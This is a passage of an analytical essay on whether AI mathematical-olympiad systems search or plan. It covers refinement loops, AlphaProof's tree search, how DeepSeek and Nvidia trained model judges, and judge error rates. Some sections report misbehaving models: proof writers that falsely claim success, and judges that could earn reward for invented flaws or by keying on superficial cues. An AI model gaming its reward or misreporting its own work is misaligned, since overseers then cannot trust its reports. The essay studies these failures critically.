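| Majority vote | Many complete answers | Fresh attempts | Number of attempts that agree | No rule | Fixed number of attempts | No |
| Best-of-n with self-selection | Many complete proofs | Fresh attempts | The model compares or scores them | No rule; the best one is the output | Fixed number of attempts | Only in the broad sense |
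| Generate-verify-refine loop | One or more complete proofs | Fresh attempts and rewrites | Model judge's scores and criticisms | Rewrite the current or highest-ranked proofs | A proof passes or the budget runs out | Yes, local search |
| Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaProof | Partial proofs in Lean | One more proof step | Lean's check and a learned estimate of promise | Follow promising branches of the tree | A complete proof or the end of the budget | Yes, tree search |

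Majority voting works for contests like the AIME, where a program can count how many attempts gave the same number, but not for proofs, because two correct proofs rarely match.

AlphaProof fits every part of the definition. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), each node of its tree is a proof state, meaning what remains to be proved, and each edge is a tactic, a Lean command that carries out one step. The program moves down from the root to a leaf, where it tries new tactics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as inspired by AlphaZero. As in AlphaZero, a network estimates how promising a position is, and the program backs out of branches that fail, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains. The number of visits to each branch then guides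 the choice of step. If a tactic splits a goal in two, as induction does, the program has to prove both parts.

### The argument over best-of-n

Best-of-n is arguably search because it generates candidates, tests them and keeps the best. Poole and Mackworth list random sampling as a version of local search that always starts again and never improves a candidate. Best-of-n also fits Yudkowsky's 2021 description of search as finding an input that scores high. The method can be very effective. Moshkov and colleagues report that a system called Nomos achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam by writing proofs in parallel, scoring them and consolidating the results, without rewriting proofs in response to criticism.

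But Newell and Simon's fuller account described search as "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures", and best-of-n modifies nothing. It stores no partial proofs, so a good lemma in the fifth attempt can't help the sixth. It can't move computation from a weak attempt to a strong one or return to the last sound step of a failed proof. All the attempts could run at the same time without changing the result. Newell and Simon said the critical question for a system with limited resources is always what to do next, and best-of-n has no step that decides this.

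A simple calculation shows how much checking partial proofs can help. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right 68% of the time. A whole attempt succeeds about 2% of the time, so the model needs about 50 attempts on average, or 500 steps, to write one correct proof. If a checker caught each bad step at once and the model could retry only that step, it would need about 15 steps. The saving is smaller for real proofs, because Lean rejects invalid steps but accepts valid ones that don't help complete the proof. This is partly why AlphaProof needs to estimate how promising a partial proof is.

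Best-of-n is therefore better described as selection than as search, because the evaluation comes too late to influence anything the model writes.

### What 128 attempts achieve

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the probability that 128 independent attempts all fail is 0.98<sup>128</sup>, or about 7.5%. The chance of at least one correct proof is therefore about 92%. It is 48% with 32 attempts, 73% with 64 and over 99% with 256.

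This calculation needs the success rate on one particular problem, but an evaluation usually gives an average over many. Imagine 100 problems on which single attempts succeed 2% of the time overall:

- If the rate is 2% on every problem, 128 attempts at each will produce a correct proof for about 92 of them.
- If it is 10% on 20 problems and zero on the rest, they will produce one for about 20.
- If the model always solves two problems and never solves the others, they will produce one for two.

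Attempts by one model are correlated because they come from the same network. If the first attempt fails, the other 127 are more likely to fail too, since the model may lack the key idea for the problem. Poole and Mackworth note that local search can't show that a problem has no solution, and a failed set of samples can't show that no proof exists.

Moshkov and colleagues varied their instructions partly to "decorrelate" the first proofs. Doubling the number of attempts barely helped the version Nvidia trained with reinforcement learning, but it helped the fine-tuned version more. With 128 attempts instead of 64, the fine-tuned version had an accepted proof for 11 problems instead of 7, though the total score of its best proofs for all 30 problems rose by only six points out of 210.

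The other condition is that something must recognise a correct proof. At a 2% success rate, 128 attempts contain on average two or three correct proofs and about 125 flawed ones, so choosing one at random succeeds 2% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Suppose instead a judge accepts every correct proof but also some flawed ones, and the program submits one of the accepted proofs at random.

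| Flawed proofs the judge accepts | Chance of submitting a correct proof, 128 attempts | The same with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 89% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% | 29% |

If the judge accepts one flawed proof in a hundred, sampling more than 128 attempts barely helps, because flawed proofs that pass accumulate as fast as correct ones. Harder problems need a stricter judge. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the same judge limits the chance of submitting a correct proof to about 9%, however many proofs the model writes. A formal verifier avoids this limit if the formal statement matches the problem. DeepSeek found that the proofs its model rated highest were much better than its average proof. That finding is therefore as important as the number of samples, though DeepSeek's own verifier did the scoring.

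### Why refinement loops are harder to exclude

Most of the objections to calling best-of-n search don't apply once a program sends criticised proofs back for rewriting. The evaluation then affects what the model writes next, and the best candidates receive more of the computation. Nvidia's program picks proofs from every round so far, so it can return to an earlier version when a rewrite makes a proof worse, which is a form of backtracking. Each rewrite also has a single parent, so Nvidia's researchers could trace accepted proofs to their first-round ancestors. The pool therefore forms a set of trees whose nodes are whole proofs.

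The loops closely match the textbook description of local search. Huang and Yang's version improves one solution at a time and starts again when a run fails, which Poole and Mackworth would call a walk with random restarts. DeepSeek's and Nvidia's programs run many such walks that compete for computation. The model can also use the criticisms to identify what to change, which a bare score would not allow. If a report points out that the second lemma lacks a proof, the model can work on that lemma, just as the solver in the algebra example notices an unwanted CX and removes it.

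DeepSeek's and Nvidia's researchers both call this method search. Shao and colleagues describe DeepSeek's procedure under the heading "High-Compute Search" and say its parallel attempts are meant to "explore diverse proof strategies". Moshkov and colleagues use the same heading and describe Nvidia's system as "an iterative search that generates, verifies, and refines candidate proofs". Nvidia based its procedure on DeepSeek's, so the shared label doesn't reflect two independent judgements, but the definition of search also supports it.

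The loops still differ from AlphaProof's search because they work on whole proofs. A rewrite can repair one step and break another, or abandon the approach, whereas a step Lean has accepted stays valid. Local search can also get stuck at a candidate that no small change improves. A neat proof built on a false assumption may outrank a rough draft with the right idea, which may be one reason Nvidia lost so many eventual proofs by discarding low-scoring drafts.

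One of Nvidia's experiments suggests that the program's strategy matters less than one might expect. Under the usual rule, the program sent back the proofs with the highest average score. Under an alternative, it preferred proofs with few scores of zero, because the researchers had noticed that the lowest judgement often identified a real gap. On 51 hard problems, the program had solved 22 with the alternative after one round of rewriting, compared with 18 under the usual rule, but it ended at 44 with both. In Poole and Mackworth's account, the choice of what to pursue defines a strategy. Here, that choice affected the speed of the search but not how many problems it solved. The experiment compared only two similar rules, so it can't rule out a better one.

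### What "without explicit tree search" means

"Without explicit tree search" means that no program stores partial proofs, extends them step by step and decides which branch to follow. A system that fits this description could still run thousands of parallel attempts, use a judge to select among them or spend hours rewriting, and the model could still search within its own chain of thought. The evidence that OpenAI and Google used no such program is that neither has described one. The multi-agent component that Brown mentioned to Sequoia Capital could be anything from best-of-n to a large pool of proofs.

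Whether or not this is called search, the outer program does only a small part of the narrowing. In the earlier example, a proof has ten options at each of thirty steps. If only one of the 10<sup>30</sup> sequences works, choosing the best of 128 attempts reduces the odds against success by a factor of at most 128, and choosing from 8,000 reduces them by at most 8,000. So if the model succeeds once in 50 attempts, its own choice of steps accounts for nearly all of the narrowing. The numbers are invented, but the gap is so large that more realistic ones would probably not change the conclusion.

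This doesn't show that the model plans. Newell and Simon noted that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, because they recognise about 50,000 patterns and know what to do about each. Knowledge can replace search, so they warned against measuring intelligence by the amount of search. A model that has learned enough proof patterns might also find the right steps by recognition, as Ngo suggested with his example of the poem.

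Nvidia's loop follows a simple rule that sorts the proofs by score, sends back the top 16 with their criticisms, and stops when one passes or the rounds run out. AlphaProof also uses a neural network to estimate what is promising, but it uses Lean to check what is valid. Nvidia's loop relies on the models' judgements for both.

The program supplies the persistence, however. Each request to rewrite a proof contains that proof and a few criticisms, and the model doesn't need information about the other candidates or how long the search has run. The system as a whole keeps working towards an accepted proof, but each request is a bounded task of the kind Drexler had in mind. Hours of work on a hard problem are therefore poor evidence that the model has a lasting aim.

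The program's simplicity also makes it easy to adapt to other tasks. AlphaProof's search runs only on formal statements, but the rule to sort, criticise and rewrite is not specific to mathematics. With different instructions for the writer and the judge, the same loop could look for a business plan or a way to break into a computer network. It would find whatever the judge accepts, so its usefulness and its danger would both depend on how well the model can judge the results.

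## How a language model replaces the proof checker, and how often it errs

In the open systems, a proof counts as finished when language models accept it, so the developers had to train models to judge prose proofs. Some researchers have measured how often such judges are wrong.

### Why rewarding correct answers fails for proofs

Most reinforcement learning on mathematics has rewarded correct final answers, which a program can check. Shao and colleagues credit this method with taking language models from poor to near-perfect scores on contests such as the AIME within a year.

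The method doesn't carry over to proofs. Many olympiad problems ask contestants to prove a given statement, so there is no answer to compare. When a problem does have an answer, a model can reach it by bad reasoning. If the problem asks for the largest possible size of some set, a model can work out a few small cases, guess the pattern and collect the full reward, but an IMO marker would give it very little credit. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) describes such guessing as a common failing, along with assuming what needs proving, adding convenient assumptions and citing theorems that don't exist.

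Training models on answers also leaves them bad at judging proofs. According to Shao and colleagues, these models often rate a proof as valid even when it contains obvious errors, so a developer who used one to score proofs during training would reward many wrong ones.

### How DeepSeek trained its judge

DeepSeek first collected 17,503 olympiad problems and had one of its existing models write proofs and improve them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, the same scale that the finished judge uses.

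During training, the judge sees a problem and a proof but no official solution. It writes an analysis of any flaws and ends with a score. If *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ the judge's, the reward is

*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)

where *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. For a proof that the expert scored 0, the judge earns 1 for a score of 0, half as much for 0.5, and nothing for 1.

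This formula rewards only the score, so a judge could give a bad proof 0, list flaws that aren't there, and still earn the full reward. Invented flaws would be harmful in a generate-verify-refine loop, where the model rewrites its proof using the criticisms. DeepSeek therefore had experts mark a set of the judge's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second judge on these marks. The second judge checks the analysis against the problem and proof to decide whether the flaws exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's mark, so an accurate score with invented reasons earned little or nothing.

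The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second judge rated the quality, so these figures partly measure how well the first judge had learned to get high ratings from it.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

DeepSeek then used the judge to train the model that writes proofs. When the researchers asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even when the judge easily found flaws. They changed the reward to cover both parts of the response:

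*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The judge supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is again a product of two factors: how close the model's mark for itself is to the judge's mark, and the second judge's rating of the accompanying analysis. The table gives the rewards when the second judge finds nothing wrong with the analysis.

| Judge's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
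|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model gets a reward of 0.24 if it fails and admits it, and nothing if it fails and claims success. Its best strategy is to find and fix the flaws before answering. DeepSeek also put the marking rules in the model's instructions, with the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" A reward like this is one way to train a model to admit failure, as OpenAI's model did on problem 6, but OpenAI hasn't said how its model learned to do this. The reward also treats honesty as agreement with the judge, so a model that correctly doubted a proof the judge had wrongly passed would lose reward.

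### Labels without people

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. DeepSeek replaced the experts with a procedure that runs as follows:

1. The judge writes many separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the second judge checks several times whether the flaw is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks agree.
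3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no analysis found a real flaw, the label is 1. Proofs that fit neither case go to human experts, or DeepSeek discards them.

The procedure assumes that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training it replaced human marking entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with those of experts. Its weakness is in the fourth step, where a proof gets a 1 if the judge never notices its error. The next round of training then teaches the judge that similar proofs are correct.

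Moshkov and colleagues report that Nvidia kept most of this reward but dropped the self-assessment part, changing the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0. They give no reason for the change. The new reward adds no penalty for a false claim of success. The training set for Nvidia's fine-tuned version still contained about 236,000 judgements of proofs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, roughly four times the number of first-draft proofs.

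### Nvidia's audit of 300 proofs

Moshkov and colleagues tested Nvidia's judges on 300 proofs from a run on their 30 development problems. The sample contained the 25 proofs that the contest panel had accepted and 275 that it had not, spread across the range of scores. Each of the three versions of the model judged every proof eight times. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 provided the reference marks, and a proof counted as correct only if the jury gave it 7 out of 7. The final column of the table is calculated from the two error rates, assuming that one candidate in ten is correct.

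| Judges and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Share of accepted proofs that are correct, if 10% of candidates are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, 8 votes of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 21% |
| Reinforcement-learned version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 43% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 (used at the contest) | 1.1% | 81.3% | 65% |
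| Both trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 21% |
| Both trained versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 23% |

The rule that Nvidia used at the contest rejected more than four out of five correct proofs. Nvidia tolerated this because a wrongly accepted proof ends the search on that problem, while a wrongly rejected one stays in the pool. Relaxing the rule to 14 votes let in about one wrong proof for every correct proof it recovered.

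The two trained versions also caught each other's mistakes. Alone, the fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the reinforcement-learned version rejected six of them. When Moshkov and colleagues added the released model as a third judge, it removed only two more proofs, both of which were correct.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs and 100 of them are correct. Under the unanimous rule, the judges accept about 19 of the correct proofs and 10 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 65% of the accepted proofs are correct. If 14 of 16 votes are enough, they accept about 41 correct proofs and 153 wrong ones, so only about 21% are correct.

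Acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by the rate at which the judges accept correct proofs, divided by the rate at which they accept wrong ones. That factor is 17 for the unanimous rule (18.7 divided by 1.1) and about 2.4 for 14 votes. An accepted proof is therefore less likely to be correct on harder problems, where fewer candidates are correct. If half the candidates are correct, 94% of those that pass unanimously are correct. If one in a hundred is correct, the figure is 15%.

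These numbers are illustrative. Nvidia filled the audit set with difficult, high-scoring proofs, and Moshkov and colleagues warn that the rates are not estimates for the whole pool. The panel accepted 25 proofs, of which the jury judged 23 correct and two wrong. Since the run produced over 11,000 first drafts, the panel's error rate over all of them was probably far below 1.1%. But two wrong acceptances are too few to give a precise rate, and the 95% interval for the 1.1% runs from 0 to 2.7%. At 2.7%, the 65% in the example would fall to about 43%.

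### Errors that every judge misses

One of the two wrongly accepted proofs had only a small slip in its logic, and the jury gave it 6 points. The other, which got 0, relied on a symmetry between columns that doesn't hold, and an explicit counterexample shows that the best value it claims is wrong. All three versions of Nvidia's model gave this proof full marks in all eight of their judgements, so further readings probably would not have caught the mistake.

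At the 2026 IMO, model judges from different companies made the same mistake of giving too much partial credit. During the contest, Nvidia's system estimated its own score from its judges' average marks, and the estimate stood at about 32 points at the deadline. The outside jury later marked the same proofs and also arrived at roughly 32, but the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, for which both sets of model judges gave about four points in total and the graders gave two. The strict rule of requiring unanimous acceptance still worked, since the contest panel never accepted either of those proofs unanimously and the four proofs it did accept all received full marks from the graders.

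This also weakens the audit slightly, because the same jury supplied its reference marks. If the jury passed some wrong proofs, the true rate of wrong acceptances is higher than the rate in the table.

### Other studies of model judges

Mahdavi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Nvidia's olympiad system, had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that a much weaker model had written for two hard problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Every proof contained a critical error, and GPT-5 accepted seven. It judged 85% of the proofs correctly, but every proof it accepted was wrong. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison, or taking a majority of five votes, didn't fix the problem.

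They also found that a judge's behaviour depends strongly on its instructions. With general instructions, a small open model from the Qwen family accepted almost every correct proof in one test set, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the strict marking instructions from Huang and Yang's loop, 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct, and it still accepted 87% of the correct proofs.

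Reinforcement learning made the judge less sensitive to wording and better at judging proofs. But on problems with a known answer, the trained judge was no better at accepting only solutions with the right answer. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the training mostly taught it to notice missing justifications and adjust its strictness, rather than to follow the mathematics better.

High scores on tests of judging can also mislead, because a judge could learn superficial cues. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that calls a proof correct only if the text contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It agreed with human markers 65% of the time, more often than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. The rule worked because language models are bad at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens.

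Huang, Tang and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) report more favourable results in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They tested rejecting a proof as soon as any one reading by a language model finds a flaw. More readings kept improving the results under this rule, but hardly improved them under majority voting. That makes sense if most readings of a subtly wrong proof miss the error, because a majority will then miss it too. Their best method reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds a flaw. Using this method, GPT-5-mini caught 84% of wrong proofs and accepted 86% of correct ones. With a single reading, it accepted 92% of correct proofs, but the reported combined score implies that it caught only about two thirds of wrong ones.

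Rates of wrongful rejection can overstate how often a strong judge errs, because human graders also miss errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that human graders had passed. In nine of them it had found a critical error that the graders had missed, in nine a minor one, and in two its objection was nonsense. For the small Qwen model, 18 out of 20 objections were nonsense.

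Studies disagree about whether judging step by step helps. Mahdavi and colleagues found that it made the judge stricter but less accurate overall. *LemmaBench* (2026), a test built from research mathematics, reports that a step-by-step judge tends to reject proofs over imprecisions that people would ignore. But in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a strict step-by-step checker caught all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones, while the three standard judging procedures repeatedly accepted invalid proofs from the same set. The checker stalled on the other three valid proofs because they relied on conventions that experts leave unstated. A set of 21 proofs is too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that step-by-step judges are too strict partly because they object to omissions that experts accept.

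*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which compares the quality of different models' proofs, considered using language models to judge whether proofs were correct. It found the strongest judges too expensive for its purpose, and the cheaper ones too inaccurate or biased towards certain models' proofs.

### The claim that models cannot check themselves

Two years before Nvidia's result, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models can neither plan nor verify their own plans. By that argument, a loop like Nvidia's shouldn't work. They recommended using a model to suggest candidates and a sound outside program, meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer, to check them.

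Kambhampati and colleagues disputed the common expectation that models would improve by criticising their own work. That expectation assumes that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, which they said is true of reasoning but not of retrieval. If a model answers by recalling something similar from its training data, the difficulty of the task makes no difference, and the model has no advantage when it checks. They also noted that a language model takes the same time to produce each word however hard the question is.

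In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four settings. These were the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24; graph colouring, in which linked points of a network must have different colours; planning how to stack blocks; and the same kind of planning disguised by unrelated names for the actions. GPT-4 answered, then either checked its own answer or received a correct program's verdict, for up to 15 rounds.

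| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks and names the first error | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 96% | 7% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 55% | 87% | 15% | 19% |
| Stacking blocks, disguised | 4% | 0% | 8% | 97% | 0.5% |

Self-checking made the results worse in three of the four settings, mostly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and then replaced them with wrong ones. In graph colouring it accepted a smaller share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, so its approval was slight evidence that an answer was wrong. In graph colouring and the disguised planning problems, asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, with a program to pick out a correct answer, did about as well as giving it feedback that named its first error.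 Repeated asking did worse than feedback in the Game of 24 (28% against 38%) and in stacking blocks (68% against 87%). With up to 25 attempts, it overtook the 15 rounds of feedback everywhere except in stacking blocks. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a sound checker.

The olympiad results contradict the general claim. Nvidia's panel also rejects most correct proofs, but it accepts them at 17 times the rate of wrong ones, even on a set chosen to be difficult. Its judges were versions of the model that wrote the proofs. Kambhampati and colleagues had also argued that models could not improve by writing plans, criticising them and training on the results. DeepSeek's last two rounds of training came close to this for proofs, although the judges had first learned from expert marks. A reasoning model also writes more on harder problems,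 which weakens the argument about constant time per word.

But the 2024 paper said that models had no reason to be good critics "unless" they trained on corrections as well as correct answers, and a footnote allowed that a model could learn to verify plans if nobody required a guarantee. DeepSeek's expert-marked proofs and analyses are corrections of this kind. Stechly and colleagues knew of no such training for GPT-4, so their experiments remain good evidence about models not trained as critics.

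Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) also argued that fine-tuning a model on planning turns the task into retrieval from memory, so improvement after training doesn't show that the model can plan. The same argument could apply to judging proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that their training changed strictness more than understanding, which is consistent with this. But the argument applies poorly to new olympiad problems, because a judge cannot have memorised the flaws in proofs that nobody had written before.

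The 2024 position has held up best on the lack of a guarantee, since a wrong proof can still pass 24 judgements in a row. The recommended alternative also has drawbacks, as Le Duc and Liberti (2025) found in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*. One copy of GPT-5 wrote proofs and another checked them. Once the checker accepted a proof, GPT-5 translated it into Lean, a person confirmed that the formal statement matched the original, and Lean checked the proof. They reported solving five of the 2025 IMO problems and nearly a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But the translation took much longer than they expected, and they warned at the top of the paper that readers should not yet take any of the proofs as correct. Even when the procedure works, it certifies only the Lean proof, and the prose proof that GPT-5 started from could still contain a mistake.

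## What the written reasoning shows about search and planning

Judges see only a model's finished proof. To learn whether the model searched for it, outsiders would need its chain of thought, but for the 2025 models they have only the fragments that Brown and Hsu described. Hsu also told Scientific American that the project had taught the model to work on hard problems for a long time while "making steady progress". These remarks suggest trial and revision, but they are impressions of text that outsiders cannot read. Open models are the best substitute, because researchers can read their reasoning, delete parts of it and observe the effect.

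### Problem 1 worked as a search

Problem 1 of the 2025 contest shows what search could look like on an olympiad problem. It concerns the points (*a*, *b*) where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers and *a* + *b* is at most *n* + 1. These points form a triangle with *n* points along each edge. The task is to draw *n* different lines that together pass through all of them. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any edge of the triangle. For each *n* of at least 3, how many of the lines can be sunny?

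The answer is 0, 1 or 3. The reasoning below follows Evan Chen's solution in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025), with one wrong guess added for illustration. It reconstructs how a solver might think, and no model wrote it.

1. Start with *n* = 3, which has six points. Drew (2025), in *IMO 2025 Livesolve (Day 1)*, a retired contestant's account of attempting the paper, began here too because it is the smallest case.

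2. Try each number of sunny lines. The lines *x* = 1, *x* = 2 and *x* = 3 cover everything, and none is sunny. The lines *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 miss only the point (2, 2), which the sunny line *y* = *x* covers, so one works. Three work as well: *y* = *x*, 2*x* + *y* = 5 and *x* + 2*y* = 5 cover two points each.

3. Two sunny lines seem impossible, so look for a reason. If one of the lines runs along an edge, it covers three points and leaves a smaller triangle of three. Two lines have to cover those three points, so one of them passes through two, and any line through two of them is parallel to an edge. At most one line is then sunny. If no line runs along an edge, each covers at most two of the six points, so each must cover exactly two. The only way to do this joins every corner to the middle of the opposite edge, which makes all three lines sunny.

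4. Guess that for larger *n*, too, all the lines can be sunny. For *n* = 4 the edges of the triangle hold nine points. A line that doesn't run along an edge meets the edges at no more than two points, so four sunny lines reach at most eight. The guess is wrong.

5. Look again at why it failed. The count never used the fact that the lines were sunny, only that none ran along an edge. In general the edges hold 3(*n* − 1) points and *n* such lines reach at most 2*n* of them, which is too few whenever *n* is 4 or more. So every solution for *n* ≥ 4 includes a line along an edge.

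6. Remove that line. What remains is the same problem with *n* − 1 in place of *n* and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this leads down to *n* = 3, where the possible numbers are 0, 1 and 3. In the other direction, adding an edge line turns any solution for *n* = 3 into one for a larger triangle.

| Step in the solution | Closest move in a search algorithm |
|---|---|
| Trying 0, 1, 2 and 3 sunny lines when *n* = 3 | Expansion: generating the next options |
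| Checking that three lines reach all six points | Evaluation, in the form of a test for the goal |
| Ruling out two sunny lines | Pruning: discarding a branch |
| Giving up the guess that every line can be sunny | Backtracking |
| Proving that an edge line must exist and removing it | No good match; it replaces the problem with a smaller one |

The last row gives the central step of the proof. A search program could accept such a step if something proposed it, but expansion and backtracking don't explain where the proposal comes from. Chen also redraws the grid as an equilateral triangle, so that its three edges look alike, and remarks that the idea of a sunny line isn't very important to the problem. A solver who spent hours trying out sunny lines would therefore be searching in an unpromising place.

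The dispute about planning also matters at steps 5 and 6, because two solvers who reached them in different ways would write the same sentences. One might look for an edge line because removing one would shrink the problem, which is goal-directed cognition in the ordinary sense. The other, having seen hundreds of induction proofs, might try removing a line out of habit and find that it works.

### What the finished proofs leave out

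Google's model instead removes all the non-sunny lines at once, in the proof given in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025). Suppose *V* of the *n* lines are vertical and the line *x* = *a* isn't one of them. The column at *a* holds *n* + 1 − *a* points, and each of the *n* − *V* non-vertical lines covers at most one of them. So *n* + 1 − *a* is at most *n* − *V*, which means *a* is greater than *V*. The vertical lines must therefore be exactly the first *V* columns. The same argument works for the other two directions. Removing all these lines leaves a triangle with *k* points per edge, which the *k* sunny lines must cover alone. Counting edge points then shows that *k* can't exceed 3, and the proof checks 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn.

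This proof gives its answer before any argument for it and includes no failed guesses. As with a textbook proof, a reader can't tell from the text whether the model wrote it after hours of failed attempts or in one pass.

The solutions researchers have published for other models are also final texts, and their quality varies widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the loop built by Huang and Yang, ruled out two sunny lines at *n* = 3 by splitting into cases by how many points the remaining line covers. In the solution that Balunovic and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's o4-mini also reduced the problem to a smaller triangle and gave the right answer. But it introduced a key claim with "One checks easily", so it may only have guessed the pattern from small cases. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), human experts gave a model's solution all seven points.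 The small model in *QED-Nano* (2026) reached a wrong answer and scored zero, with or without agent software around it.

### Why writing down steps adds computing power

There is a firm theoretical reason to expect that real work happens in the chain of thought. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, writes one token at a time, passing everything written so far through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer text gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. Each new pass can read the tokens already written and build on them.

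Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone reads out a list of swaps. The obvious way to find the ball at the end is to follow it through the swaps one at a time. Most complexity theorists believe that a network with few layers can't do this in one pass if the list is long enough. If the network writes down the ball's position after each swap, each pass only has to handle one swap.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of reasoning steps it writes. With no written steps, it can't solve every case of some simple problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. This result, like most in the area, assumes standard conjectures about computation. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight.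 If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow any procedure that keeps track of a fixed number of possible states, as with the cups. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, which is computer scientists' usual standard for an efficient method. The constructions assume a slightly idealised transformer.

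Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar conclusion for networks that store numbers with limited precision, as real ones do. They proved that *T* written steps are enough to solve anything that a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can solve. They also trained transformers on four tasks, three of which seem to require working one step at a time: combining permutations (as in the cups example), squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a logic circuit. Without a chain of thought, the networks needed a very large number of layers or failed. With one, they succeeded once they had at least a few layers. The chain mattered much less on the fourth task, modular addition, which a network can do in parallel.

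These proofs show that a suitable network exists, but not that training finds it or that a trained model uses its chain in this way. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) closes part of that gap with a result that applies to any transformer, however it was trained. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a fixed number of passes can reach, and proves that when something unrelated replaces a model's chain, the model's accuracy on sufficiently long inputs can't exceed that ceiling. The result gives a useful number only when the ceiling is known, and nobody knows it for olympiad problems.

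Even where the theory applies, it concerns serial work, which is different from search. Following a ball through a hundred swaps takes a hundred steps in order, but there is only one thing to do at each step, so there are no options to weigh or abandon. The theory explains how a model that writes for hours can do things that the same model can't do immediately, but it doesn't establish whether the model is planning during those hours.

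### What models lose without the chain

He and colleagues tested their prediction on a relative of the cups problem, in which an object has 60 possible orientations and the solver has to combine a list of rotations. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every rotation were always right, for lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the finished chain of results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Networks trained without a chain could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Models that wrote down only some of the running results did no better than guessing.

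The same study posed the problem in words to Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. The models needed their chain of thought, scoring at most 3% without it, but even with it none exceeded 7.5% on lists of more than eight rotations.

The researchers then tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, on mathematics problems with short answers. Each model wrote a full chain of thought, the researchers altered it, and the model had to answer at once. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's by 82 points on the 2024 AIME. With filler, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems. The largest model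 solved the most, but in this comparison the share of problems that depended on the chain did not shrink with model size.

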